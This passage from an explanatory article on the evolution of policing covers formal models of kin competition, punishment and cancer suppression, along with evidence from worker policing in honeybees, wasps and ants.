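The total saving across a group is about the same at any size. It is 0.875 in a group of eight and 0.99 in a group of a hundred, many times the cost in both cases. But in the group of a hundred, the member that bears the cost receives only 0.0099 of that 0.99. In Frank's formula, this small share doesn't matter because the cost shrinks along with the benefit.

### Competition between relatives

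El Mouden and colleagues modelled how individuals move and compete for places, and found that large groups disfavour policing. Policing also evolves less easily in their models when relatives compete more with each other. Suppose a group of birds doubles the number of young it rears, but all the young must compete for the same ten nest sites. The next generation still has ten nesting birds from that group, so the extra young bring it no advantage. Kin competition cancels the benefit of policing in the same way, because policing spreads only if productive groups contribute more descendants to the population.

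El Mouden and colleagues used both a heuristic "open" model and a "closed" island model. In general, an open model treats relatedness and the amount of local competition as separate numbers that the modeller chooses, while a closed model derives both from group size and the rate of movement between groups.

We can illustrate the open approach by adding local competition to the fixed-cost formula. Let q be the share of competition for places that takes place within the group. At q = 0, a group that rears twice as many young has twice as many descendants, and at q = 1 it has no more than any other group. If a mutant polices slightly, its own fitness rises by rz − c per unit invested, and its group's average fitness rises by r(z − c). Local competition takes back a share q of the group's gain, so the mutant's net gain is

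rz − c − qr(z − c)

Local competition also makes members compete harder, because a group gains less by being productive. Their stable competitiveness without policing rises from 1 − r to (1 − r)/(1 − qr). With this value for z, policing invades when

r(1 − r)(1 − q)/(1 − qr)² > c

The table shows the largest group of strangers in which this holds.

| Competition within the group (q) | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 |
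|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 18 | 8 |
| Half | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 80 per cent | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| All | none | none | none |

If half of the competition is local, the maximum group size halves. But among close relatives (r above one half), a little local competition makes policing slightly easier to start, because the increase in competitiveness outweighs the loss of the group's advantage.

With Frank's shrinking cost, local competition makes policing easier to start at any relatedness, because the limit on c becomes (1 − r)/(1 − qr). For ten strangers with half of their competition local, the limit rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. Local competition makes unpoliced groups even less productive, and in Frank's formula the cost of policing falls with productivity. Kin competition is therefore an obstacle mainly when the cost of policing does not fall in this way.

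### When the young stay at home

In an island model, a large population is spread over many islands, each with room for N adults. The adults breed and die, some of the young leave for other islands, and the young on each island then compete for the N places. If few leave, the members of an island become close relatives. Raising relatedness r toward one half increases r(1 − r), the largest loss of fitness at which policing invades, but the young that stay also compete with their relatives, which may offset this benefit.

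The table shows both effects on islands of ten adults, again with a fixed cost of policing, and assumes that each offspring inherits its traits from a single parent. The share of competition that is local is the square of the fraction of young that stay, because a group's extra young add to competition at home only if they stay, and only that same fraction of their competitors there were born in the group.

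| Young that leave | Relatedness (r) | Competition within the group (q) | Limit on c without kin competition | Limit on c with kin competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Half | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A tenth | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| A hundredth | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

In this simple case, the two effects cancel exactly, so movement between groups does not change the result, though group size still does. No matter how few of the young leave, members are as competitive as ten strangers would be, at 0.9, and policing invades at the same costs. With c at 0.1, it still invades only on islands of two to eight adults. With Frank's cost, the condition is still N > 1/(1 − c).

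This agrees with a well-known result about helping. El Mouden and Gardner explain in *Nice natives and mean migrants* that low dispersal increases both the relatedness of neighbours and the competition between them. In the simplest case these effects cancel, so the dispersal rate has no effect on the evolution of helping or harming. Changes to the life cycle can make helping evolve more easily, such as when adults survive to breed again, productive groups can grow, or relatives leave together and found new groups. Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, argue that the cancellation is not exact even in the island model.

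Biologists also disagree about the role of kinship in the evolution of punishment. Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues (2007) modelled a spatially structured population and concluded that kinship, either genetic or cultural, is part of the reason punishment evolves. Cultural kinship means that neighbours resemble each other because they learned their behaviour from the same people.

### Why policing lasts longer than it would take to explain its start

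When policing has a fixed cost c, it persists more easily than it invades because members of a policed population compete harder. Local competition widens this gap. In groups of ten unrelated members with half of their competition local, policing invades only if c is below 0.05. Once policing is nearly complete, competitiveness is about 18, twice its value without local competition, and policing persists if c is below about 0.95.

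Larger groups also make it harder for policing to invade but easier for it to persist. In a group of a hundred strangers with no local competition, policing invades only at costs below 0.0099 but persists at costs up to 0.99. In a group of three, the limits are 0.22 and 0.67.

### Punishment costs little when cheats are rare

In all these formulas, members spend resources on policing whether or not anyone is competing, whereas people who punish cheats may have to spend them only when somebody cheats. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) used this difference in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* to explain how punishment could persist in large groups of unrelated people.

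Suppose a person loses 0.2 units by cooperating, and a punisher loses a further 0.2 if everyone else cheats, and proportionally less if fewer do. When half the group cheats, a punisher has 0.1 units less than someone who cooperates without punishing. When only 2 per cent cheat, the difference is 0.004. But without punishment, a cooperator has 0.2 units less than a cheat, however rare cheats are.

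Boyd and colleagues simulated a population of many groups. People copied others who were doing better, mostly within their own group but sometimes from another, which has a similar effect to migration. Groups sometimes came into conflict, and those with more cooperators were more likely to win and replace the losers. Without punishment, cooperation lasted only in small groups. With punishment, it lasted in much larger ones, because conflict between groups had to offset only the small disadvantage of punishing rather than the large disadvantage of cooperating.

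Conflict between groups can favour cooperative groups only if some groups contain many more cooperators than others, and migration reduces these differences. Punishment helps to maintain them, because cheats do well only where punishers are rare. But when people often copy members of other groups, the groups become too similar and cooperation falls sharply.

The mechanism also depends on punishers having nothing to do when nobody cheats. If they had to keep watch all the time, they would be at a constant disadvantage, as cooperators are without punishment. The mechanism may not need conflict between groups. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that modest punishment can produce a great deal of cooperation without any selection between groups.

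### Punishing only when enough others will

The 2003 model explains how punishment persists better than it explains how punishment starts. A rare punisher in a group of cheats has to punish nearly everyone, usually alone. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) makes two changes to address this. Punishers act only if enough others are willing to join them, and a group of punishers can lose less in total by punishing a cheat than a single punisher would.

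In the main example, groups of 18 form at random and stay together for an average of 25 periods. At the start, punishers signal that they are willing to punish. If there are enough of them, they cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise they neither cooperate nor punish, so their only loss is from signaling. The others cooperate only after someone has punished them, to avoid further punishment. Even then, a tenth of people fail to cooperate in each period, by mistake or because cooperating is unusually burdensome for them.

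One unit is the amount a person loses by cooperating once. A person loses 1.5 units by sending the signal and 1.5 units by being punished. A lone punisher loses 1.5 units for each person it punishes, but two punishers each lose a quarter of that, and four each lose a sixteenth. In the less favourable of two cases, each act of cooperation produces 2 units, which the whole group shares.

A person who punished alone would lose about 25 units in the first period by punishing the 17 others. After that, they would lose about 2.6 units per period punishing occasional cheats and gain only 0.9 from living in a cooperative group. If four people punished, each would lose about 3.5 units at the start, including the signal, but gain about 0.6 in every later period, ending up with about 11 units. People who don't punish would end up with more, about 17. But if four is the minimum number and one of the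 four stopped punishing, cooperation would never start and that person would gain nothing, so each of the four is better off punishing.

Punishers have this advantage only in groups with exactly the minimum number of them. With fewer, their effort in signalling is wasted, and with more, any one of them could leave the punishing to the rest. So when groups form at random, punishers cannot spread when they are rare, because a punisher almost never shares a group with enough others. If they become common enough, natural selection favours them until the population reaches a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers.

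Boyd, Gintis and Bowles then let group members be slightly related. They set relatedness between different members at 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. (Counting the individual itself, as the other models here do, r is about 0.12.) If each of a rare punisher's 17 neighbours has a 7 per cent chance of also being a punisher, at least three of them will be punishers in about 11 per cent of groups. When cooperation produces 2 units, the punisher gains about 11 units in these groups and loses 1.5 in the rest, a small average loss. When cooperation produces 4 units, the gain rises to more than 50 and punishers invade. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles likewise found that punishers could invade at the higher benefit, if the minimum was two to four punishers, but not at the lower one.

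The result also held in groups of 72, and at lower relatedness if cooperation was somewhat more productive. With a minimum of four punishers, groups of 18 achieved about two thirds of the gains that were possible with higher minimums. But punishers who required a higher minimum couldn't invade a population of those who required a lower one, so the model has no way for the minimum to rise over time.

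Second-order free riders, who cooperate when they see enough signals but never punish, did less damage than in most models of punishment. They replaced those who cheat until punished, then coexisted with the punishers, whose frequency hardly changed. Punishers are protected because a second-order free rider gains nothing if its group falls below the minimum.

Cheats could also join forces to punish cooperators. Coordinated punishers can then invade a population of cheats only if those cheats never punish. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) allowed every possible strategy in a public goods game, including punishment of cooperators. It found that punishing cheats can still preserve cooperation, partly because people can see the institutions that carry out the punishment.

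### Cheaper policing in large groups

The results for fixed costs assume that a unit of policing controls only as much competition as one member produces. Controlling ten times as much is equivalent to dividing the policing cost by ten. With c at 0.1, policing would then invade in groups of up to 98 strangers instead of eight. Whether policing can start in a large group thus depends on both how much effort it takes and how the work is organised.

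Acting together is one way to reduce what punishers lose. In the 2010 model, four punishers together lose a quarter of what one would lose alone. People also seem to prefer punishing together. In experiments, Molleman, Koelle and colleagues (2019) found that the most common preference was to punish someone only if another person did too, especially among people reluctant to go first.

Groups can also leave policing to specialists. Suppose that learning to recognise cheats takes an individual 0.5 units of effort, and watching one member takes 0.01. If all hundred members of a group learn to do this and each watches one other, the average effort per member is 0.51 units. If only five specialists learn and each watches twenty members, the average is 0.035. According to *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa* (2025), a review of social behaviour in many kinds of organism, dominant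 individuals or specialised members often do the policing in animal groups.

A dominant individual has a further reason to police if it receives a large share of what the group produces. In an unpoliced group of a hundred strangers, a unit of policing saves the group 0.99 units. If c is 0.1, an ordinary member loses by policing because it gets only a hundredth of that saving. A member that takes slightly more than a tenth of the group's output gains by policing, even if no one else polices and the group is much larger. Frank's model of unequal resources does not include this advantage.

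Specialists that don't get a large share of the output need some other benefit. In a family, this may come through their relatives. Among strangers, the other members have to compensate them, and a member that leaves this to the rest is a second-order free rider. Giving five specialists 0.7 units each would take only 0.035 units from each member of a group of a hundred, but a member that refused to contribute would still live in a group with almost as much policing.

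## Why would a group of near-identical copies need policing?

In Frank's model, policing can spread when rare only if r < 1 − c, where r is relatedness within the group and c is the fitness an individual loses by policing. Exact copies have r = 1 and no competition to suppress, so the condition fails whenever c is above zero. An animal's body is also a clone, grown from a single fertilised egg, yet its cells police themselves and each other heavily.

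Ågren and colleagues describe several ways that bodies suppress cancer. Many cells with damaged DNA kill themselves, a process called apoptosis. Elephants have far more cells than humans but die of cancer less often. This may be because they have several copies of TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours, and their cells kill themselves much more readily after DNA damage. In the blood of mammals, many mutations that promote tumours also make a cell more likely to turn into a type that doesn't divide. Some tissues push out clumps of cancerous cells, and the immune system attacks tumours.

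### Errors in copying

A growing body doesn't stay a perfect clone. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* explains that the potential for conflict arises as the body grows, because mutations build up over many cell divisions. A cell passes each mutation on to all its descendants. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, some of these mutations make cells multiply too fast, and others let them remain unspecialised when they should turn into body cells. *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* treats the body as a population in which selection favours cells that compete better, even when they harm the whole.

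Frank's model doesn't include copying errors, so competitiveness in a clone stays at zero. When errors occur, selection among bodies removes competitive cells in every generation, but new ones keep appearing.

We can see the difference by holding average competitiveness at some level Z, as we did earlier to separate the two effects of relatedness. A small investment in policing then gains rZ per unit and loses c(1 − Z). When r is 1, policing invades if

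c < Z/(1 − Z)

If errors keep competition (Z) at 0.03, policing invades when its fitness cost is below about 0.031. High relatedness favors policing here because the whole clone shares the benefit and selection can't remove the competition in advance.

### An illustration with 30 rounds of copying

This example uses round numbers chosen for illustration. Suppose a founder and all its descendants copy themselves once per round for 30 rounds, which produces about a billion members. In each round, one in a thousand of the normal members' descendants turns into a competitor, and competitors never turn back.

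If competitors multiply at the normal rate, normal members make up 0.999³⁰, or 97 per cent, of the group after 30 rounds, and competitors make up the other 3 per cent. If competitors multiply 20 per cent more in each round, they make up 55 per cent of the group after 30 rounds, because the earliest ones leave so many descendants. A competitor that appears in the first round has 29 rounds left and ends up with 1.2²⁹, or about 198, times as many descendants as a normal member.

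| Extra growth of competitors per round | Competitors after 20 rounds | After 30 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 5 per cent | 3.2% | 6.3% | 11% |
| 10 per cent | 5.5% | 14% | 31% |
| 20 per cent | 16% | 55% | 88% |

Suppose that the group's output falls in proportion to the share of competitors, and that policing removes every competitor as soon as it appears but uses up a fraction c of the output. A policed clone then produces 1 − c. An unpoliced one produces 0.97 if competitors have no growth advantage and 0.45 if they have an advantage of 20 per cent per round. Policing therefore spreads if it uses up less output than competitors would destroy, which requires c to be below 0.03 in the first case and below 0.55 in the second.

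Imperfect policing can still be worthwhile. Policing that halves the competitors' extra growth, from 20 to 10 per cent per round, raises output from 0.45 to 0.86, and it spreads even if it uses up 47 per cent of that output. Halving the copying error rate instead would help less. With extra growth still at 20 per cent, competitors would make up 37 per cent of the group.

### Genes that limit conflict among cells

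The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod developed the first detailed models of this process in the 1990s, several of them with Denis Roze. In *Cooperation and Conflict in the Evolution of Individuality. I* (1997), Michod studied mutation and selection within and between organisms. In *Transitions in individuality* (1997), Michod and Roze set out a framework with two genes. The first determines whether a cell cooperates, and mutations during growth can turn a cooperating cell into one that doesn't. The second, called a modifier, changes how the group develops or how selection acts on its cells. Michod and his colleagues asked when a rare modifier that reduces conflict would spread.

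A modifier can do this by slowing or killing mutant cells, setting aside reproductive cells early, or fixing the size of the adult. In the models, a modifier that works like an immune system, which Michod called self-policing, reduces the growth advantage of mutant cells but also reduces the benefit the group gets from cooperation.

Michod and Nedelcu, in *Cooperation and conflict during the unicellular–multicellular and prokaryotic–eukaryotic transitions*, applied the framework to programmed cell death, using the following quantities.

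| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the cell-death model |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Chance per division that a cooperating cell becomes a mutant | 0.003 |
| t | Number of divisions during growth | 20 |
| b | Growth rate of mutants, where normal cells have 1 | Varied around 1 |
| β | Benefit of cooperation to the group | 3 |
| δ | Cost of policing, which lowers β to β − δ | Plotted from 0.07 to 0.11 |

A group starts from one cell. In the version of the model by Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003), in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality IV*, a group without separate reproductive cells has a fitness of

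W = k(1 + βf)

where k is the number of cells in the adult group and f is the fraction that cooperate. When β is 3, a fully cooperative group produces four times as much per cell as a group of mutants.

For organisms that reproduce without sex, this formula gives a simple condition for perfect policing. Suppose that every mutant cell dies as soon as it appears and that nothing replaces it. The adult group then has exactly as many cooperating cells as it would without policing, and only these can found new cooperative groups. With policing, the group produces 1 + β − δ per cell, and without it, 1 + βf. Policing therefore spreads when

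δ < β(1 − f)

The right-hand side is the mutants' share of the group multiplied by the benefit they fail to provide. With an error rate of 0.003 and 20 divisions, mutants that grow at the normal rate reach 5.8 per cent of the group, so δ must be below about 0.17, roughly 4 per cent of what a fully cooperative group produces. If mutants multiply 5 per cent more per division, they reach 9.3 per cent and the limit on δ rises to 0.28.

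Michod and Nedelcu studied the harder case of a sexual population, where mating can separate the modifier from the cooperative gene it protects. Some carriers of the modifier then start life as mutants, and their groups stay small because cell death slows the growth of every cell in them. When cooperation was present, the modifier always spread if it had no fitness penalty of its own. If it had one, it spread only when the cooperative groups carrying it gained enough to offset the penalty.

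They also found that mutants don't have to be selfish for policing to evolve. A mutation that harms the group and also slows the cell's own growth can favour programmed cell death, though only if policing is less of a burden than it could be with selfish mutants. In the asexual version above, mutants that multiply 5 per cent less per division still make up 3.8 per cent of the group, and policing spreads if δ is below 0.11. Defective cells are therefore enough to favour programmed cell death in this model, although biologists usually explain it as a defence against selfish cells.

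Faster mutant growth favours policing only up to a point. In the cell-death model, cooperation disappeared when b reached about 1.07, and policing could no longer spread because there was no cooperation left to protect. A rough calculation suggests why cooperation disappeared. If mutants multiply 1.07 times as fast in each of 20 divisions, a group that starts from a mutant ends up about 3.9 times as large as a normal one. Cooperation multiplies output by four at most, and new mutants reduce this gain in every generation. The illustration above avoids this problem because it assumes that each group starts from a normal founder. If founders were random members instead, 55 per cent of new groups would start from a competitor in the worst case with 30 rounds.

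Groups that start from one cell have an important protection against mutants. A mutant that gains an advantage inside a mixed group must later found new groups, which contain only its descendants and so suffer all the damage from the mutation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* reports this effect in a computer simulation. Its digital cells do work that damages their own code, and some carry an instruction that stops them from founding the next group. Cells that lose the instruction can become founders, but they pass on their damaged code. Such mutants also have less opportunity to spread within a group that starts from one cell and grows through few divisions.

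### Setting reproductive cells aside

Another kind of modifier reduces the number of mutations instead of catching mutant cells. It separates the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs or sperm, from the rest of the body early on, as Buss described. If germ-line cells divide fewer times than other cells, they accumulate fewer mutations. Mutants elsewhere in the body may still harm it, but they can't found the next generation.

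Michod and colleagues found that a germ line separate from the body evolves more easily when it starts from fewer cells and divides less. The best time to separate it depends on what the group gives up. If the group only produces fewer germ cells, the earliest possible separation is best. If the group loses the body cells that the germ line would have become, an intermediate time is best. Setting aside one cell after the first division would lose half the body, but waiting until after the fifth would lose only a thirty-second of it.

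Michod and colleagues compared the model with *Volvox carteri*, a green alga that forms hollow balls of 2,000 to 4,000 swimming cells with up to 16 reproductive cells inside. The reproductive cells stop dividing after the ninth division, while the swimming cells divide two or three more times and then never again. Biologists have found no mutants in which the swimming cells divide without limit like a cancer. But the alga also can't use cell division to grow once the embryo has formed, and Michod and colleagues think this way of preventing conflict may have limited how complex its descendants could become.

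Michod's *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001) makes the stronger claim that a group of cells can become an individual only if it has genes that reduce conflict. But the condition δ < β(1 − f) implies that a clone with few errors, few divisions and slow-growing mutants needs little policing, and none if policing harms the group more than the mutants do. The claim is more plausible for large bodies. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* similarly notes that theory predicts complete suppression of conflict is required only for complexity, and that organisms vary widely in how fully they suppress it.

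### Cells that destroy themselves

One of Ågren and colleagues' six models, described in the supplement to their 2019 paper, shows how an animal's size affects its risk of cancer. The model assumes a simple animal in which a single cancer is fatal. An animal with n cells needs about n cell divisions to grow. If each division has a chance μ of producing a cancerous cell, the lifetime risk of cancer is 1 − exp(−μn).

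Suppose that a fraction A of cancerous cells destroy themselves, and that the animal loses a fraction cA of its fitness to make this possible. (In a clone, an individual's investment a and its group's average A are the same.) The animal's fitness is then

w = (1 − cA) × exp(−μ(1 − A)n)

and selection favours more self-destruction when

μn > c/(1 − cA)

The left-hand side is the expected number of cancerous mutations during an animal's growth. The right-hand side is the relative loss of fitness from a small increase in self-destruction.

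Ågren and colleagues' main example uses ten million cells, a mutation rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per division and a policing cost of 0.05. The animal gets 1.1 cancerous mutations on average, so without policing its risk of cancer is 67 per cent and its fitness is 0.33. The right-hand side of the condition never rises above 0.053, so selection increases self-destruction until every cancerous cell destroys itself, and fitness rises to 0.95. With a cost of 0.6, selection would stop when about three quarters of cancerous cells destroyed themselves.

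With a cost of 0.05, self-destruction starts to evolve in animals of more than about 450,000 cells. Ågren and colleagues concluded that self-destruction should matter for organisms with millions of cells or more. Buss and Maynard Smith disagreed about whether the cells of a body need policing. In the model, Maynard Smith's view holds for small animals, where cancer is rare enough for relatedness to suffice, and Buss's view holds for large ones such as humans, who have about ten trillion cells.

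The mutation rate is the least certain part of this estimate. Michod's group and Ågren and colleagues both started from about 0.003 mutations per genome per division. Michod's group assumed that every mutation destroys cooperation, which they acknowledged was unrealistic. Ågren and colleagues assumed that only one mutation in about 26,000 causes cancer. They combined measurements of how often a mutation cuts a protein short with a guess that one in a thousand such mutations causes cancer. If that fraction were ten times smaller, the minimum size would be ten times larger.

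The two models also differ in how mutants cause harm. In Michod's model, damage grows with the mutants' share of the group, so their growth rate matters a lot. In the cancer model, one mutant is enough to kill the animal, and the mutants' growth rate is left out. If the mutants in the ten-million-cell animal grew at the normal rate, only about 26 cells would be cancerous on average, a share that would hardly affect output in Michod's model.

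Ågren and colleagues also assumed that a cancer dies with the body it came from. This is nearly always true, but the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils spread from one animal to another. The tumours seem able to take hold because the devils have little variety in the genes that help the immune system recognise foreign tissue. The devils now appear to be evolving resistance. Plants and fungi seem to have fewer harmful cancers than animals. Nobody knows exactly why, though rigid cell walls may stop tumours from spreading.

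### When the police mutate

A cancerous cell that destroys itself leaves no further descendants. Ågren and colleagues explain that self-destruction can evolve only because it benefits the cell's clonemates, which carry the same gene for it. Every cell inherited that gene from the founder, so all of them share the burden and the benefits of policing. In Frank's groups of strangers, by contrast, a member that polices does worse than neighbours that don't. A clone at first contains no cells without the gene, so selection on policing acts almost entirely between clones with the gene and clones without it.

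Relatedness for the policing trait therefore stays close to 1 while errors create differences in competitiveness. Putting a slightly lower r into Frank's condition can't capture this, because the condition uses one relatedness for both traits and assumes that competitiveness has reached its stable level.

Eventually the policing gene mutates too. Suppose that in the illustration each cell carries one gene for self-destruction, which mutation disables in one in a thousand cases per round. A competitor with a working gene dies at once, so competitors survive only in lineages that have already lost the gene. If competitors grow 20 per cent faster, they make up about 0.6 per cent of the group after 30 rounds, compared with 55 per cent without self-destruction.

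This assumes that losing the policing gene doesn't help a cell by itself. If policing slows the growth of the cells that do it, cells without the gene have an advantage, and second-order free riders appear inside the clone. If they multiply 10 per cent more per round, they make up 14 per cent of the group after 30 rounds, before any of them has become a competitor. Neither Michod's cell-death model nor the cancer model includes errors in the policing gene, so both probably overestimate how well policing holds up in large groups.

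Selection between groups limits the damage if each new group starts from one member. A founder without the gene produces a group with no police. If competitors grew 20 per cent faster, that group would produce less than half as much as a policed one and leave fewer descendants.

Animals also have ways to make their policing harder to lose. The elephant's extra copies of TP53 may help, because several would have to fail before a cell lost the function entirely. Animal cells also link the controls for division to those for self-destruction, so a mutation that speeds up division often triggers the cell's death. The immune system can attack a cancerous cell even if that cell has lost its own genes for self-destruction.

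## Do real groups police as the models predict?

Social insects are the easiest groups to test the models on, because much of the competition in a colony happens through egg-laying, and biologists can move and count eggs. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so the relatedness rule predicts that workers should destroy each other's eggs. In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher put worker-laid and queen-laid male eggs into colonies that had a queen. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs were left, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs.

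Egg death alone cannot explain why workers remove so many worker-laid eggs. Four studies have compared hatching rates. Two found that worker-laid eggs hatch less often than queen-laid eggs, one found no difference, and one found that queen-laid eggs do slightly worse. A modest difference in hatching could not account for the loss of 99 per cent of worker-laid eggs in a day. Many of these eggs must also be alive, because honeybee colonies that have lost their queen rear males from them.

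The workers also removed more than half of the queen's eggs. Policing would be a heavy burden if this happened in ordinary colonies, but the experimenters had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* followed eggs that nobody had touched. Over two of the three days before hatching, workers wrongly removed 9.6 per cent of the queen's eggs from the cells where males develop and 4.1 per cent from the cells where workers develop. The queen refilled 85 and 61 per cent of these cells within three days, so the lasting loss was about 1.5 per cent in both kinds of cell. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of the policing cost c in an insect, although it leaves out the time workers spend inspecting eggs.

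### Ten species compared

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, asked whether effective policing makes workers stop laying. They studied the honeybee and nine wasp species, the only species with enough data. They defined policing effectiveness as one minus the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid eggs, which was 98.5 per cent in the honeybee experiment. They estimated the share of laying workers from dissections, counting a worker as a layer if her largest egg cell had reached half its mature size.

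| Species | Relatedness among workers | Policing effectiveness | Layers, colony with queen | Layers, colony without queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee (*Apis mellifera*) | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| *Vespula germanica* | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 32% |
| *Vespula vulgaris* | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| *Vespula rufa* | 0.58 | 72% | 9.2% | 20% |
| *Dolichovespula saxonica* | 0.62 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
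| *Dolichovespula sylvestris* | 0.68 | 92% | 9.3% | 14% |
| Hornet (*Vespa crabro*) | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| *Dolichovespula norwegica* | 0.71 | 94% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| *Dolichovespula media* | 0.71 | 93% | 5.7% | 11% |
| *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). More workers laid where relatedness was higher (0.82), the opposite of what self-restraint among relatives would produce. In colonies without a queen, where workers do not police, fewer laid where relatedness was higher (−0.79). This matches the model by Wenseleers and colleagues, in which relatedness restrains workers when nobody polices them but effective policing overrides it. The results also fit models in which policing discourages competition better than they fit Frank's first formula, in which members compete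 harder as policing increases.

The model fits the measured proportions less closely. Its simplest version predicts that the proportion of layers in a colony without a queen is 1 − r. That gives 25 per cent for *Polistes chinensis*, very close to the 26 per cent found. But it gives 70 per cent for the honeybee and 29 per cent for *Dolichovespula norwegica*, where dissections found 36 and 8 per cent. The more general version lets output fall as (1 − z)ᵏ, where z is the proportion of layers, and gives a stable proportion of (1 − r)/(1 − r + kr). Values of k between about 2 and 5 would fit the other nine species. With k at 3, a colony loses 27 per cent of its output when a tenth of its workers lay, so the first layers would have to do much more damage than the simplest version assumes.

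The prediction that low relatedness favours policing had the weakest support. The correlation between relatedness and policing was −0.60, which was significant only in a one-tailed test, where only a difference in the predicted direction counts. Nine of the ten species belong to one family of wasps, and related species can resemble each other just because they share ancestors. Wenseleers and Ratnieks therefore repeated the analysis on differences between neighbouring branches of the evolutionary tree, and all four relationships remained.

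A closer comparison comes from three wasps of the genus *Vespula*. According to *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp*, *V. rufa* queens mate with few males, while queens of the other two species mate with more. In policing trials, 9 of 28 worker-laid eggs survived in *V. rufa*, but none of 120 in *V. vulgaris* or 114 in *V. germanica*. Among adult males that the researchers could assign to a queen or a worker, workers' sons made up 11 per cent in *V. rufa* and none of 171 in *V. vulgaris*.

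### Policing where relatedness gives no reason for it

Workers police in nine of the ten species in the table, but their relatedness is below one half in only two of them. The hornet is the clearest exception to the rule. Its queens usually mate once, but only 1 of 79 worker-laid eggs survived 16 hours in trials, compared with 46 of 72 queen-laid eggs. Wenseleers and colleagues list three ants and another wasp that are also singly mated and have workers that police. They concluded that policing must bring these colonies some other benefit, such as higher output or a brood with more females.

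Where many workers lay eggs, they may police for a simpler reason. A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the colony's other males, so she gains by replacing another worker's egg with her own, however often the queen has mated. Ågren and colleagues treat such cases as a by-product of competition rather than policing that evolved to reduce selfishness, though the colony may still benefit. This could explain policing in *Polistes chinensis*, where a third of the workers lay, but is unlikely to explain it in the hornet, where fewer than 3 per cent do.

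Larger comparisons of species have reached different conclusions about whether relatedness explains policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004) compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. Workers' sons should be rarer where queens mate more often if workers police to favour closer relatives, but not necessarily if they police to keep the colony efficient. The study found no such pattern, and a summary published with it, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), presented efficiency as the better explanation. Wenseleers and Ratnieks replied in 2006 with a comparison of about 90 species. They found workers' sons to be about 100 times rarer where the relatedness theory predicts policing, according to *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006). Lecture slides from the University of Sussex put the probability of such a strong link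 arising by chance at one in ten billion.

The larger sample is good evidence that relatedness affects who produces the males. It is weaker evidence about policing, because workers' sons can also be rare where workers seldom lay or where the queen eats their eggs. It also doesn't rule out efficiency as a reason for policing. Relatedness may explain much of the difference between species, while gains in output may explain why workers police in species with singly mated queens.

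The Cape honeybee of South Africa provides a clearer test of the two explanations. In other honeybees, a worker's unfertilised egg becomes a male, but in this subspecies it becomes a female that is nearly a copy of the worker. Other workers are about as closely related to this female as they are to the queen's daughters, so they gain nothing in relatedness by eating the egg. Yet in an experiment with 240 eggs of each kind, Cape workers removed worker-laid eggs significantly faster than queen-laid ones, and colonies whose workers laid more eggs also removed more. Either policing benefits the colony in some other way, or Cape bees have kept a habit that evolved in ancestors whose workers' unfertilised eggs became males.

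Some Cape workers do escape policing. In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape honeybees north into the range of another subspecies. Cape workers entered its colonies and laid eggs despite the resident queen, and the resident workers failed to remove the eggs. The parasites all descend from one worker, and the colonies they invade usually die. Policing by egg-eating stops only the eggs that workers recognise as worker-laid, and this lineage got past that check and spread from colony to colony.

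Egg recognition can also weaken within a colony. Queens of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* mate with a single male, and workers eat worker-laid eggs. For a 2024 paper, *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, researchers kept groups of workers without a queen and gave them queen-laid eggs, worker-laid eggs or none. At the start, no more than 4 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived a day in any group. After nine weeks, 77 per cent survived with workers that had lived among worker-laid eggs, compared with 24 per cent with workers given queen-laid eggs and 18 per cent with workers given none. The ants apparently learn to tolerate whatever eggs are common around them, so cheating may be harder to stop once it is common.

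*Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* tests whether group size matters in the same ant, using workers from 15 colonies at sizes of 60 to 80, 200 to 300 and more than 1,000 workers. Workers from young, small colonies tolerated worker-laid eggs, while those from large colonies destroyed them. Relatedness does not change as a colony grows, so it cannot explain the difference. The result fits the idea that small colonies can rely on self-restraint, because one worker that lays eggs instead of working does them a lot of harm. But young queens' eggs lack the chemical marks found on older queens' eggs, so workers in small colonies may be unable to tell queen-laid eggs from worker-laid ones.

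### Bacteria under imposed equality

Unlike these studies, an experiment published in 2010 tested the central step in Frank's argument, that cooperation spreads once group members can no longer gain at each other's expense. It used *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases molecules called siderophores to collect iron. Any cell nearby can use the iron, so a strain that makes no siderophores can live off one that does. The researchers mixed the two strains and let them evolve, with competition between them either free or repressed. Selection favoured siderophore producers only where competition was repressed.

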